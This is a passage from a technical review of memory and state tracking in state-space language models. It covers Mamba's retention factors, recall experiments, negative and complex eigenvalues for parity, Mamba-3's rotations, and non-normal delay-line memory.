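The bound's strength depends on A_max. At 0.99, a stored value can keep at most 0.004% of its size after 1,000 tokens. But in the slow Mamba-2 heads that Chen and colleagues found, with timescales of about 2.7 million tokens, up to 99.4% can remain after 16,000 tokens. The theorem guarantees eventual forgetting but doesn't rule out useful memory over any particular length of text. The bound also assumes the largest factor at every step, so a single large Δ can make the real influence far smaller than the bound.

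In Mamba models of several sizes, Wang and colleagues found that influence fell roughly exponentially with distance, both before and after training. They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two models with 7 billion parameters to retrieve it. Mamba-Codestral did better when the statement was near the end, while the position made little difference to Mistral, a transformer. This result fits the bound, but interference from later text could produce the same pattern even if influence did not fall with distance.

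In another test, they added noise to images that the models read pixel by pixel. Noise in the last 32 of 1,024 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, close to chance, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. Fading makes the last pixels more influential, but unfamiliar pixels could also produce large step sizes (Δ) that erase what the layer had stored from the rest of the image. Summing Δ over the noisy pixels would test this.

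### Why depth might make tokens alike

If each layer reaches only a limited distance back, stacking more layers should extend the reach. Wang and colleagues found that deeper Mamba models benefited more from long contexts, but only up to a point. With 2,048-token contexts, models with more than 48 layers did worse than models with 16.

They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become increasingly similar from layer to layer. A mode's state is a running average of its inputs, so it varies less than they do. Let bₜ be the input written at token t, T the length of the text and A_min the smallest retention factor. Under certain conditions, the largest difference between any two states satisfies

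max |hₜ − hₛ| ≤ (1 − A_min^(T−1)) · max |bₜ − bₛ|

One condition is that the retention factor and Δ add to at most 1. The released Mamba code violates it in every mode with |A| ≤ 1, because exp(−Δ) + Δ is always greater than 1. The exact zero-order hold satisfies it because its two weights add to exactly 1.

The guaranteed smoothing is also tiny unless all modes are slow. The factor in front is 0.99997 with A_min = 0.9 and only 100 tokens, and 0.87 with A_min = 0.999 and 2,048 tokens. The theorem covers only the state, but a block also has output weights that vary with the token and a residual connection that carries each token's own representation forward.

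The measurements are better evidence of smoothing than the theorem is. In a Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, the average difference between tokens shrank rapidly in the deeper layers, faster than in a transformer of the same size. This doesn't show that smoothing caused the poor results of very deep models, because those models are also narrower than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that width matters a great deal for copying. A Mamba with 150 million parameters and 12 wide layers copied perfectly, while one of the same size with 24 narrower layers reached 16% accuracy.

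### One mode that never forgets and one that always does

The problems described by the two theorems have opposite remedies, since factors near 1 extend memory and factors near 0 preserve the differences between tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore fix one mode in each channel at 1 and another at 0, and train the rest, a method they call polarization. The mode at 1 is the running sum from the first example, and the mode at 0 holds only the current input. The table gives Mamba's recall accuracy for sequences with different numbers of key-value pairs.

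| Fixed modes | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4% | 81.8% | 36.0% |
| None | 4 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 33.5% |
| One at 1 | 2 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 56.4% |
| One at 0 | 2 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| One at 0 | 4 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Both | 2 | 99.2% | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| Both | 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 81.6% |

With two layers, the mode at 1 accounts for the whole improvement, and adding the mode at 0 makes little difference. With four layers, the mode at 0 by itself raises accuracy on 256 pairs by 19 points, although that mode retains nothing from earlier tokens. The four-layer model with both modes performs best, but the main comparison has no four-layer model with only the mode at 1, so it doesn't show how much the mode at 0 contributes to that result.

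The layer has one running sum in each channel, and Mamba multiplies every channel's output by a gate computed from the current token. A query could therefore select the channels that contain its value, which may explain why a running sum improves recall. A drawback of never forgetting is that, under white noise, the sum's typical size grows with the square root of the text's length.

*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* separates retention from readout more cleanly, using a task of copying 50-character strings. Its experiments varied the initial retention factors, the initial step sizes, the convolution, and how closely the weights that read from the state matched those that write to it. In the original Mamba, only starting the retention factors near 1 made a large difference. In Mamba-2, matching the reading and writing weights also helped, even with the usual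 retention factors, and combining the two changes worked better than either alone. The eigenvalues at initialization would show the change in retention factors but not whether the weights matched.

Step sizes might also limit retrieval in trained models. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues trace a bottleneck in Mamba-130M to the bias that helps set Δ in layer 20. Steering the model's activations raised its score on a hidden-statement test from 84% to 92%. This isn't yet evidence that layer 20 has the wrong timescales, because steering activations is different from changing the bias. Layer 20 was also not among the layers that mattered most in the passkey experiment.

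### Mamba forgets some content more than other content

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) examined what the state of a trained Mamba retains from ordinary text in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They ran a frozen model on passages of 4 to 256 tokens and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct each passage from the first model's final state. For Mamba-130M, the ROUGE F1 score, which measures the overlap between the original and the reconstruction, fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 66.6 at 256. At 256 tokens, the score also depended heavily on the passage's content.

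| Text of 256 tokens | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

In news articles, the reconstruction omitted 50.8% of numbers, more than any other part of speech, and 35.8% of organization names. The 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted fewer (22.7% and 12.3%), but the two categories still ranked highest. When a passage consisted of one token repeated many times, the smaller model usually got the token right but the number of repetitions wrong.

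Distance can't explain these differences, because all the passages in the table are equally long. Retention factors don't easily explain them either, because once the layer has stored a number and the word right after it, the same later factors multiply both traces in a given mode. If the word survives and the number doesn't, the layer must have written the number more weakly, put it into faster-decaying modes, or failed to keep it separate from other content. Measuring Δ and the input weights at each number, and the cumulative retention afterward, would help distinguish these causes.

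Hossain and colleagues link the losses to rarity in the training data, where each distinct number appeared 14 times on average and each distinct determiner about 16,000 times. The losses may also arise because the decoder is a language model, which can guess a missing "the" from context but not a missing "42". Some of the words that seem to be in the state may therefore be correct guesses by the decoder.

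The evidence on position is less clear. According to the study's text, the model forgot tokens at the beginning of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, but the plot's caption gives the reverse. The decoder generates text from left to right, so its own errors could also accumulate toward the end.

### Which component pairs the key with the value

Two models can recall equally well through different mechanisms. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied these mechanisms in small two-layer models that read 32 key-value pairs and answered one query. They changed the relevant key, which made the model answer incorrectly, and then restored the original internal representation at a single position between the two layers. If the model then answered correctly, that position carried the information.

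In the transformer, restoring the representation at the value worked. The first layer had attached the key to its value, and the second layer then looked up the value. This two-step mechanism is called induction. In nearly all the Mamba models, restoring the representation at the query worked instead, so the first layer had retrieved the answer by itself.

Within that layer, the short convolution paired each key with its value. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task reasonably well, it carried the key past its value to the next key in the sequence, where the recurrence could store the key and value together. Mamba failed the task without the convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but covering two tokens was enough. A slow mode can't make up for a missing convolution, because it can only preserve a pairing that has already been made.

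Okpekpe and Orvieto found almost the opposite. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. Adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its score from 2% to 99%, so attention needed the convolution to pair keys with values, but Mamba apparently didn't. The experiments differ in number of layers, number of queries and training procedure, and it isn't clear which of these matters. The retention factor could in principle do some of the pairing, because a value's Δ scales the trace of the key just before it. But it also scales all older traces, and neither study tests whether Mamba pairs keys with values this way.

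Poor training can also be mistaken for poor memory. In more than 3,000 runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which coarser searches had missed. They suspect that decay makes the gradients vanish. Cumulative retention, calculated from the spectrum, gives the size of that effect for each mode. Some spectra from models that failed at recall, such as those in the six-model comparison, may therefore reflect unsuccessful training more than a limit of the architecture.

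The convolution matters less when keys and values aren't adjacent. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which a grammar determines which symbols belong together, at varying distances. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, and at the largest size it gave the correct answer an average probability of 93.4%. On this task it used two-layer induction, like the transformer. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a related mechanism in larger models of both types, in which one head summarizes a segment of the text in a single token and a later head retrieves the relevant information from these summaries.

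### Following a fact through the layers

Recalling a fact learned in training is a different task, because the answer isn't in the prompt. To complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", a model has to connect the name with basketball and carry the result to the last token. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, replaced the name with Pelé's in Mamba-2.8B, then restored the original internal representations one at a time. Up to about layer 46 of 64, restoring the representation at the last token of the name helped recover the original answer, but restoring the one at the last token of the prompt did not. After that layer, restoring the last token of the prompt recovered the answer almost completely. Blocking the convolution and recurrence at that token had a strong effect in layers 47 to 50, which suggests that these operations transfer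 the fact there.

Eigenvalues alone can't locate such a transfer. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) therefore combined them with removal experiments in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. On 672 factual prompts that all their models answered correctly, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's tokens to the last token in nine neighboring layers at a time. As in the earlier study, blocking it in the later middle layers did the most damage.

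They then sorted the features in each layer by exp(A) and blocked either the slowest-decaying third or the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the slow third did nearly as much damage as blocking everything, while blocking the fast third did almost none. The pattern held in Mamba, Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. Blocking the flow from other tokens instead had similar effects in slow and fast features, so slow features aren't more important for everything.

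This is the most direct evidence so far that the learned spectrum helps identify which parts of a layer carry information between tokens. Endy and colleagues call the result correlational, because slow features may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as the size of their weights. Like the plots of exp(A) discussed earlier, the ranking leaves out Δ. The prompts are also so short that even features with fairly large decay rates could carry the subject to the end. A test of whether retention itself makes the difference would rank features by their cumulative retention between the subject and the last token, and compare groups with equally large outputs.

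## Parity, counting and Mamba-3: the sign and phase of eigenvalues

The timescale is much less informative for state-tracking tasks, where a layer has to update its stored value with every relevant input, than for recall tasks, where it has to return the value unchanged. The formula τ = −1/ln|λ| uses only the magnitude of an eigenvalue, so it gives an infinite timescale for 1, −1 and exp(2πi/3), which all have magnitude 1. But multiplying by 1 leaves a mode unchanged, multiplying by −1 flips its sign, and multiplying by exp(2πi/3) rotates it by 120 degrees.

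### Counting with signs and angles

The simplest state-tracking task is parity. The model reads zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A single mode can do this if its state starts at 1 and the model multiplies it by −1 for every one and by +1 for every zero, without adding any input to it. The state is then 1 after an even number of ones and −1 after an odd number.

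Counting modulo 3 means reporting the remainder after dividing the number of 1s in the input by 3. A sign has only two values, so this task needs a rotating mode, which turns by 120 degrees for each 1 and stays still for each 0. The table follows both modes through a short input, alongside a mode that stores its starting value.

| | Start | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
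| Storing mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity mode | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Modulo-3 mode | 0° | 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |

All three modes keep their full magnitude at every step, so their timescales and cumulative retention are identical. A plot of the eigenvalues in the complex plane would distinguish them, but it would not show which input triggers which factor. If the parity mode flipped on zeros instead of ones, it would track the parity of the zeros, and the plot would look the same on inputs with equally many zeros and ones.

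To compute parity, the eigenvalue has to depend on the input. A mode with a fixed eigenvalue of −1 changes sign at every step, so its sign shows only whether the position is even or odd. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) notes that this is enough for strings of all ones, where the position equals the count. For strings that mix zeros and ones, a single layer must have both negative eigenvalues and input dependence. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit have many complex eigenvalues, but these don't depend on the input.

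Magnitude still matters, because with factors of ±0.99 the state keeps the correct sign but fades as fast as any mode at 0.99. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) considers exact tracking, for inputs of any length, on tasks in which every update can be undone, such as parity. It proves that in a single diagonal layer with finite precision, a mode that shrinks, grows or drifts on any input contributes nothing to this tracking. We can therefore use a mode's timescale to rule it out as an exact counter, but not to confirm that it is one.

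### Which eigenvalues the tasks require

A layer with an eigenvalue of 1 could avoid negative factors by counting the 1s in the input and leaving the readout to determine whether the count is odd or even. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, point out that the count grows with the length of the input, so storing it takes more bits, and that the readout has to learn a function that flips each time the count rises by 1. They therefore ask what a network can do at finite precision, when each number has a fixed number of bits.

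Their first theorem covers any finite stack of layers with the update hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ), whether or not A is diagonal. Such a network can solve parity at all lengths only if some input gives A a negative or complex eigenvalue in at least one layer. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) had already proved this for diagonal layers, including Mamba.

The proof uses a string of ones. Suppose a mode has eigenvalue 0.9 and each one adds 1 to it. The state climbs towards 10 in ever smaller steps. After 140 inputs the step is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, while neighboring 32-bit numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so the stored value stops changing. The correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even, so no readout can recover it from the constant state.

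*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that the theorem holds for floating-point numbers but fails for unsigned integers, which can wrap around when they overflow. It gives a nonnegative layer whose state alternates between 15 and 7, because in four-bit arithmetic adding 8 to 15 gives 7, and adding 8 again gives 15. Neural networks normally run their recurrences in floating point, so the limit applies in practice.

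Grazzi and colleagues' second theorem covers counting modulo m when m is not a power of two. A one-layer network can do this only if the matrix for the repeated input has a complex eigenvalue. With only real eigenvalues, the state under a constant input eventually settles or alternates between two values, and two values can't represent three remainders. Multiple layers with real eigenvalues can count modulo a power of two because they can work like the digits of a binary counter. One layer flips at every 1 in the input, and the layer above flips only when the lower layer returns to its starting value, so together they count modulo four.

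For deeper layers, the theorem requires a product of successive transition matrices to have a complex eigenvalue, but no single matrix needs to have one. This makes no difference for diagonal layers, since products of real numbers are real. But in delta-rule layers, two reflections with real eigenvalues can multiply to a rotation with complex eigenvalues.

Both theorems give necessary conditions. A layer with a negative eigenvalue may still fail at parity, either because its state changes sign on the wrong inputs or because training does not reach the solution.

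### Extending Mamba's range to −1

To test the idea, Grazzi and colleagues replaced Mamba's retention factor s = exp(ΔA), which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. This also changes how to read a timescale from Δ and A.

| Δ × decay rate | Factor in ordinary Mamba | Factor with extended range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.987 |

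In the extended model, a small step size gives about half the usual timescale, here 50 steps instead of 100. A very large step size reverses the state's sign and keeps almost all of its magnitude, whereas in ordinary Mamba it erases the state. Someone who summed Δ as in ordinary Mamba would therefore mistake a sign flip for a reset.

The models were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs as scaled accuracy, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. The arithmetic task is to evaluate an expression modulo a fixed number.

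| Model | Factor range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 100% | 24.1% |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 1.7% | 31.4% |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 100% | 97.1% |

With negative factors, both models solved parity, but Mamba was still far from solving arithmetic, as one would expect of a diagonal layer with real eigenvalues.

Shakerinava and colleagues separated the effects of eigenvalue sign and phase in single-layer models. They included the Adaptive Unitary SSM, a diagonal layer whose eigenvalues always have magnitude 1 and phases that depend on the input. Each input in their task is a number, and the model must report the running total modulo 2, 6, 24 or 60. They trained the models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest tested length at which accuracy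 was above 90%.

| Addition modulo | Mamba | Mamba, −1 to 1 | Adaptive Unitary SSM | Nonlinear recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (parity) | failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | failed | failed | 940 | 1,000 |
| 24 | failed | failed | 260 | 1,000 |
| 60 | failed | failed | 240 | failed |

The unitary layer's useful length falls as the modulus grows, although its timescale is infinite for every modulus. A likely reason is the limited precision of its angles. If the layer represents each total modulo 60 directly as an angle, neighboring totals are 6 degrees apart, so an accumulated error of 3 degrees can confuse them. A systematic error of only about 0.01 degrees per input would reach that limit over 240 inputs.

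The benefits for language were mixed. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, and all trained stably with the extended range. DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better at both 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, though the larger model's average on standard benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 52.4%. A 370-million-parameter Mamba improved its benchmark average from 47.3% to 48.2% but predicted text worse on all four datasets used to test longer contexts, including code and mathematics. Negative factors are also harder to implement in Mamba-2 and some related layers, which compute cumulative retention by adding logarithms, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

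### Mamba-3: a decay times a rotation

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, get around this obstacle by separating magnitude from phase. They group the state into pairs of numbers. At each token, a pair goes through the transition

ρₜR(θₜ), with ρₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ)

where R(θₜ) is a rotation by the angle θₜ. Its eigenvalues are ρₜ·exp(iθₜ) and ρₜ·exp(−iθₜ). All pairs in a head share the retention factor ρₜ, but each pair has its own angle, and the layer computes both from the current token. Mamba-3 also lets A depend on the input, though Lahoti and colleagues found that this made little difference to performance.

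A value that the layer stored at token j reaches token t with two changes. Its size has shrunk by the product of the retention factors in between, exactly as in Mamba-2. Its direction has turned by the sum of the angles:

θⱼ₊₁ + θⱼ₊₂ + … + θₜ

In a parity solution, this sum is 180 degrees times the number of ones since token j. Cumulative retention measures only how much the magnitude shrinks, so a full description of a Mamba-3 mode must include both cumulative retention and the sum of the angles.

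Lahoti and colleagues prove that the layer produces the same output if it rotates the input and output weights, rather than the state, by the angles accumulated so far. The implementation uses this form, so its recurrence multiplies the state only by the positive number ρₜ. Someone who extracted eigenvalues from the recurrence in the code would find no negative or complex ones, and might wrongly conclude that the layer can't solve parity.

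The method closely resembles the rotary position encoding used in many transformers, except that the angles in rotary position encoding depend only on position. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity with its own rotations, 1.6% with standard position-based rotations and 2.3% without rotations.

### What the rotation learns

In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) asked whether the phase is responsible or whether simply linking the state's numbers in pairs helps. They describe each pair as a spring with friction. A lightly damped spring oscillates as it comes to rest, which corresponds to complex eigenvalues, while a more heavily damped one returns without oscillating, which corresponds to real eigenvalues. They built overdamped and critically damped versions of Mamba-3, whose state pairs remain linked but can't oscillate.

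The models had one layer for parity and modulo 3, and three layers for arithmetic. The maximum length of the training sequences rose to 160 symbols, and the test sequences had 224. The scores are again scaled accuracy.

| Model | Parity | Modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100% | 95.26% | 95.68% |
| Fixed rotation | 4.05% | 0.85% | 25.49% |
| No rotation | 3.03% | 0.78% | 48.95% |
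| Critically damped | 3.22% | 0.32% | 1.97% |
| Overdamped | 3.27% | 0.58% | 81.60% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91% | 0.04% | 36.76% |

On parity and modulo 3, only input-dependent rotation worked. The arithmetic results are less clear, since the overdamped model reached 82% without any oscillation. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they concern all sequence lengths and this test used only one. Arithmetic scores also vary a lot between studies. Mamba-3 without rotation scored 49% here and 1.5% in Lahoti and colleagues' version of the task.

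Liang and Song also looked at the angles in the trained models. In the parity model, one state pair turned by 0.50 degrees on a zero and by 179.51 degrees on a one. In the modulo-3 model, a pair turned by 0.21 and 119.78 degrees. These are close to the ideal angles, but they selected these pairs and don't claim that every pair behaves this way.

The small errors can add up over long inputs. If both turns go in the same direction, the parity pair gains half a degree on every zero and loses about as much on every one, so the errors nearly cancel on a balanced string of 224 symbols. On a string of 224 ones, they would total 110 degrees and leave the pair pointing closer to the wrong answer than to the right one, though other pairs may compensate. Testing the model on strings of ones, which the impossibility proof relies on, would show whether it has learned parity in general or only for balanced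 strings.

The retention factor ρ also limits the counter. A mode keeps at least half its size over 224 steps only if ρ averages at least 0.997. Since ρ is below 1, the exact tracking theorem implies that the counter will eventually fail in finite precision, unless rounding makes ρ exactly 1.

### Editing phase in a trained language model

Parity is an artificial task, and a language model might have rotations without depending on them. Liang and Song therefore edited the rotation angles of two pretrained Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters. In the single-input variant (SISO), each token adds one product of an input-weight vector and a value vector to a head's state, and in the multi-input variant (MIMO), it adds several. Liang and Song measured perplexity on the last 100 tokens of passages from the PG19 books. At 64,000 tokens, the unedited models had perplexities of 20.60 and 20.52.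 The table shows perplexity after each edit as a multiple of the unedited model's.

| Edit in all layers | SISO, 2K | SISO, 64K | MIMO, 2K | MIMO, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute decay among heads | 5.43 | 6.08 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Shuffle angles among pairs | 2.38 | 7.25 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Set all angles to zero | 3.22 | 41.33 | 9.34 | 15.08 |
| Reverse all angles | 7.22 | 74.10 | 3.52 | 3.60 |

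The last row is the most striking for anyone reading spectra, because reversing the angles raised the single-input model's perplexity by a factor of 74 without changing the eigenvalues of any transition matrix. The eigenvalues stay the same because a rotation by θ has the same two eigenvalues as a rotation by −θ. Reversal did change the match between each rotation and the weights that write to and read from it. Shuffling the angles among the pairs of a head also preserves that head's eigenvalues at each token, because the pairs share one retention factor.

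Setting the angles to zero (41.33) and permuting decay (6.08) aren't comparable edits, so the gap between them doesn't show that phase matters more than decay. Setting the angles to zero removes phase altogether, whereas permuting decay only gives each head another head's rates, which may be similar. A comparable edit to decay would give every head the same retention factor. Shuffling angles is closer to permuting decay, and in the single-input model the two did similar damage at 64,000 tokens (7.25 and 6.08). In the multi-input model, shuffling angles was clearly worse.

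A more general objection is that any such edit puts the model in conditions absent from its training. The input and output weights were learned together with the rotations, so removing the rotations may stop those weights from working properly without showing what rotation is useful for. Another of Liang and Song's experiments supports this objection. They let the model process a 64,000-token passage normally and removed the rotation only for the last 100 tokens, from the input weights, the output weights or both.

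| Rotation removed from | SISO | MIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 9.04 | 4.89 |
| Output weights | 12.18 | 5.74 |
| Both | 2.08 | 2.90 |

Removing the rotation from both writing and reading did less harm than removing it from only one. Without any rotation, the model can still read the most recent tokens in the direction it wrote them, and only older content is misaligned. Much of the damage from removing one rotation must therefore come from a mismatch between writing and reading.

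The perplexities also suggest that interference harms the edited models more than lost memories do. The unedited single-input model scored 21.09 with 2,000 tokens of context, about the same as with 64,000, so a model that lost everything older than 2,000 tokens would still score around 21. With all angles set to zero, perplexity was 68 at 2,000 tokens and 851 at 64,000, so the older text must interfere with how the model processes recent text.

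Liang and Song suggest that rotation normally limits this build-up, because successive inputs partly cancel in a rotating mode. At 64,000 tokens, removing rotation raised the cosine similarity between the retained state and the new input from 0.29 to 0.47 in the single-input model and from 0.24 to 0.50 in the multi-input model. The typical size of the state grew by only 24% and 20%, which seems too little to explain the 41-fold and 15-fold rises in perplexity, although the state sizes are medians over all heads and could hide a few extreme ones. The same cancellation can also hurt performance, as on PathX, where the Linear Recurrent Unit succeeded only with restricted phases.

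The importance of phase also depends on the task. When Liang and Song set the angles to zero in groups of neighboring layers, accuracy on factual relations changed only modestly and occasionally improved. But for many of these groups, accuracy dropped substantially on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on the preceding passage.

### Training without rotation

Training a model without rotation from the start avoids the objection, since its weights can adapt to its absence. Liang and Song did this for multi-input models with 187 million and 444 million parameters, training on 100 billion tokens of educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) with a context of 2,000 tokens. In the models with rotation, half of the state's channels could rotate.

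| | 187M without | 187M with | 444M without | 444M with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu perplexity | 16.32 | 16.18 | 12.68 | 12.60 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 38.04 | 32.97 | 18.38 | 17.19 |
| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 43.63% | 43.43% | 50.18% | 51.08% |
| Long-document tasks (LongBench-E) | 9.76 | 9.53 | 10.61 | 13.22 |

On ordinary text, rotation lowered perplexity by less than 1%. On PG19, the models with rotation had lower perplexity at every length from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, and for the larger model the gap widened at 16,000 tokens and beyond. But the models without rotation also stayed stable far beyond their training length. So if a pretrained model collapses when its phase is removed, the collapse measures how much that model depends on phase, but overstates how much phase adds to what a model can learn.

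Something else must keep Mamba-3 stable at long lengths, but Liang and Song leave open what it is. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several other ways, including a normalization of its input and output weights, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevents the collapse seen in Mamba-2.

The gain on long-document tasks at 444 million parameters comes entirely from the three few-shot learning tasks and the two code-completion tasks, which improved by an average of 7 points. Scores on the other eight tasks fell slightly on average, including those on the two synthetic tasks, counting passages and finding the right one. Better code completion would fit the idea that rotation helps with state tracking, and DeltaNet also improved on code with negative eigenvalues. The few-shot gains have no such obvious explanation, and the smaller model showed no overall gain.

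### When the order of updates matters

Angles add up to the same total in any order, so adding them works for counting but not for tasks such as following a ball under shuffled cups, where swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that one diagonal layer with input-dependent complex eigenvalues can track exactly those reversible systems in which order doesn't matter.

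Adding layers sometimes helps. For three cups, one layer can record whether the number of swaps so far is odd, and a second can rotate its state by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on that record. Shakerinava and colleagues wrote this solution down, but none of their two-layer diagonal models learned a solution that worked on long sequences. When they started a model close to the written solution, it learned the task and handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training.

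With five objects, no fixed number of diagonal layers is enough. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) had already reached this limit with a different argument. It showed that constant-depth circuits can simulate S4 and Mamba, even if numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured, such circuits can't track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. They can compute parity, so Mamba must fail at parity for a different reason, which is that its eigenvalues can't be negative. In the paper's experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences of rearrangements grew longer, while a nonlinear recurrent network needed only one.

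Mamba-3 has the same limit. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) shows that Mamba-3's rotations all share one fixed set of complex eigenvectors, so their order doesn't affect the result. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds an input-dependent reflection and reports that the modified model tracks rearrangements of five objects better than standard Mamba-3. The reflection's axis can change from token to token, so the transition matrices no longer share their eigenvectors.

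## Delay lines and delta-rule layers: when eigenvectors decide what is remembered

A delay line shows that eigenvalues can be a very poor guide to memory, even in a fixed recurrence. Suppose a layer has 100 units in a row. At every step, each unit passes its value to the next, the first unit takes in the new input, and the last unit's old value is discarded. The state holds the latest 100 inputs exactly, and nothing older. The transition matrix has ones just below its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so all 100 are zero, and the timescale formula gives zero steps.

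The memory function, used earlier to compare S4D's starting spectra, equals 1 for each of those 100 inputs, the maximum for a state of this size. The same layer would appear as pure forgetting in the summary plots of the six-model comparison, because all its eigenvalues lie below 0.5.

The zero eigenvalues are also sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. If the last unit feeds back into the first with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, each eigenvalue becomes a 100th root of that weight, so all 100 rise from 0 to 0.79 in magnitude, while the contents of the state hardly change. The opening section's 20 evenly spaced modes of magnitude 0.99 behave like a delay line with 20 units and a feedback weight of 0.82.

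### Eigenvectors that overlap

Two units are enough to see the cause. The matrix

A = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]]

is a Jordan block. It has a single repeated eigenvalue and only one eigenvector direction, so no change of coordinates makes it diagonal. Its powers are

Aᵏ = [[0.9ᵏ, k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹], [0, 0.9ᵏ]]

The diagonal entries decay as 0.9ᵏ, the rate set by the eigenvalue. The upper right entry is the first unit's response to a pulse in the second. It rises to 3.87 at about step 10, when 0.9ᵏ has fallen to 0.35, and takes about 47 steps to fall to 1/e. An ordinary mode with eigenvalue 0.9 falls to 1/e in 9.5 steps.

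Exact Jordan blocks are rare, but nearby matrices behave almost the same way. Changing the lower eigenvalue to 0.89 makes the matrix diagonalizable, and the response becomes 100·0.9ᵏ − 100·0.89ᵏ, which still reaches a peak value of 3.71. The coefficients are this large because the two eigenvectors are less than one degree apart.

A matrix with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is normal. For a normal matrix, the largest eigenvalue magnitude raised to the power k is the largest fraction of its length that any state can keep after k steps. For a non-normal matrix, the eigenvalues determine only the eventual rate of decay, and a state's length can change at very different rates before then. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any state in one step. The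 Jordan block's singular values are 1.53 and 0.53, so it can lengthen a state by up to 53% in one step even though its eigenvalues are below 1.

### Memory in chains of neurons

Neuroscientists studied this kind of memory well before state-space layers existed. Many assumed that holding a memory after the stimulus ends requires positive feedback, which in a linear network means an eigenvalue near 1. Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that passing activity along a chain can also hold a memory, including in recurrent networks that function as chains. Such a network can also add up its inputs. In the delay line above, an output that sums all 100 units returns the total of the last 100 inputs, as a mode with eigenvalue 1 would over that span.

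Ganguli and colleagues asked in 2008 how well such memories survive if random noise enters every unit at every step. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio of each past input in the current state and summed it over all delays. For a normal matrix, the total is exactly 1 for any number of units, while a non-normal network of N units can reach at most N. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) compares chains, whose totals grow in proportion to N, with identity and random orthogonal matrices, whose totals stay at 1. It attributes the chains' higher totals to transient amplification, in which the chain enlarges the signal for about N steps before losing it.

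A short calculation shows why amplification helps. Let each link multiply the value it passes on by g, and let each unit add noise of variance 1 per step. After k steps, the signal's squared size is g²ᵏ and the noise variance beside it is 1 + g² + … + g²ᵏ. If g is above 1, the signal outgrows the noise that later units add. For 100 units, the totals are:

| Factor per link | Total signal-to-noise ratio | Size of a pulse in the last unit |
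|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 75 | 6 × 10²⁹ |

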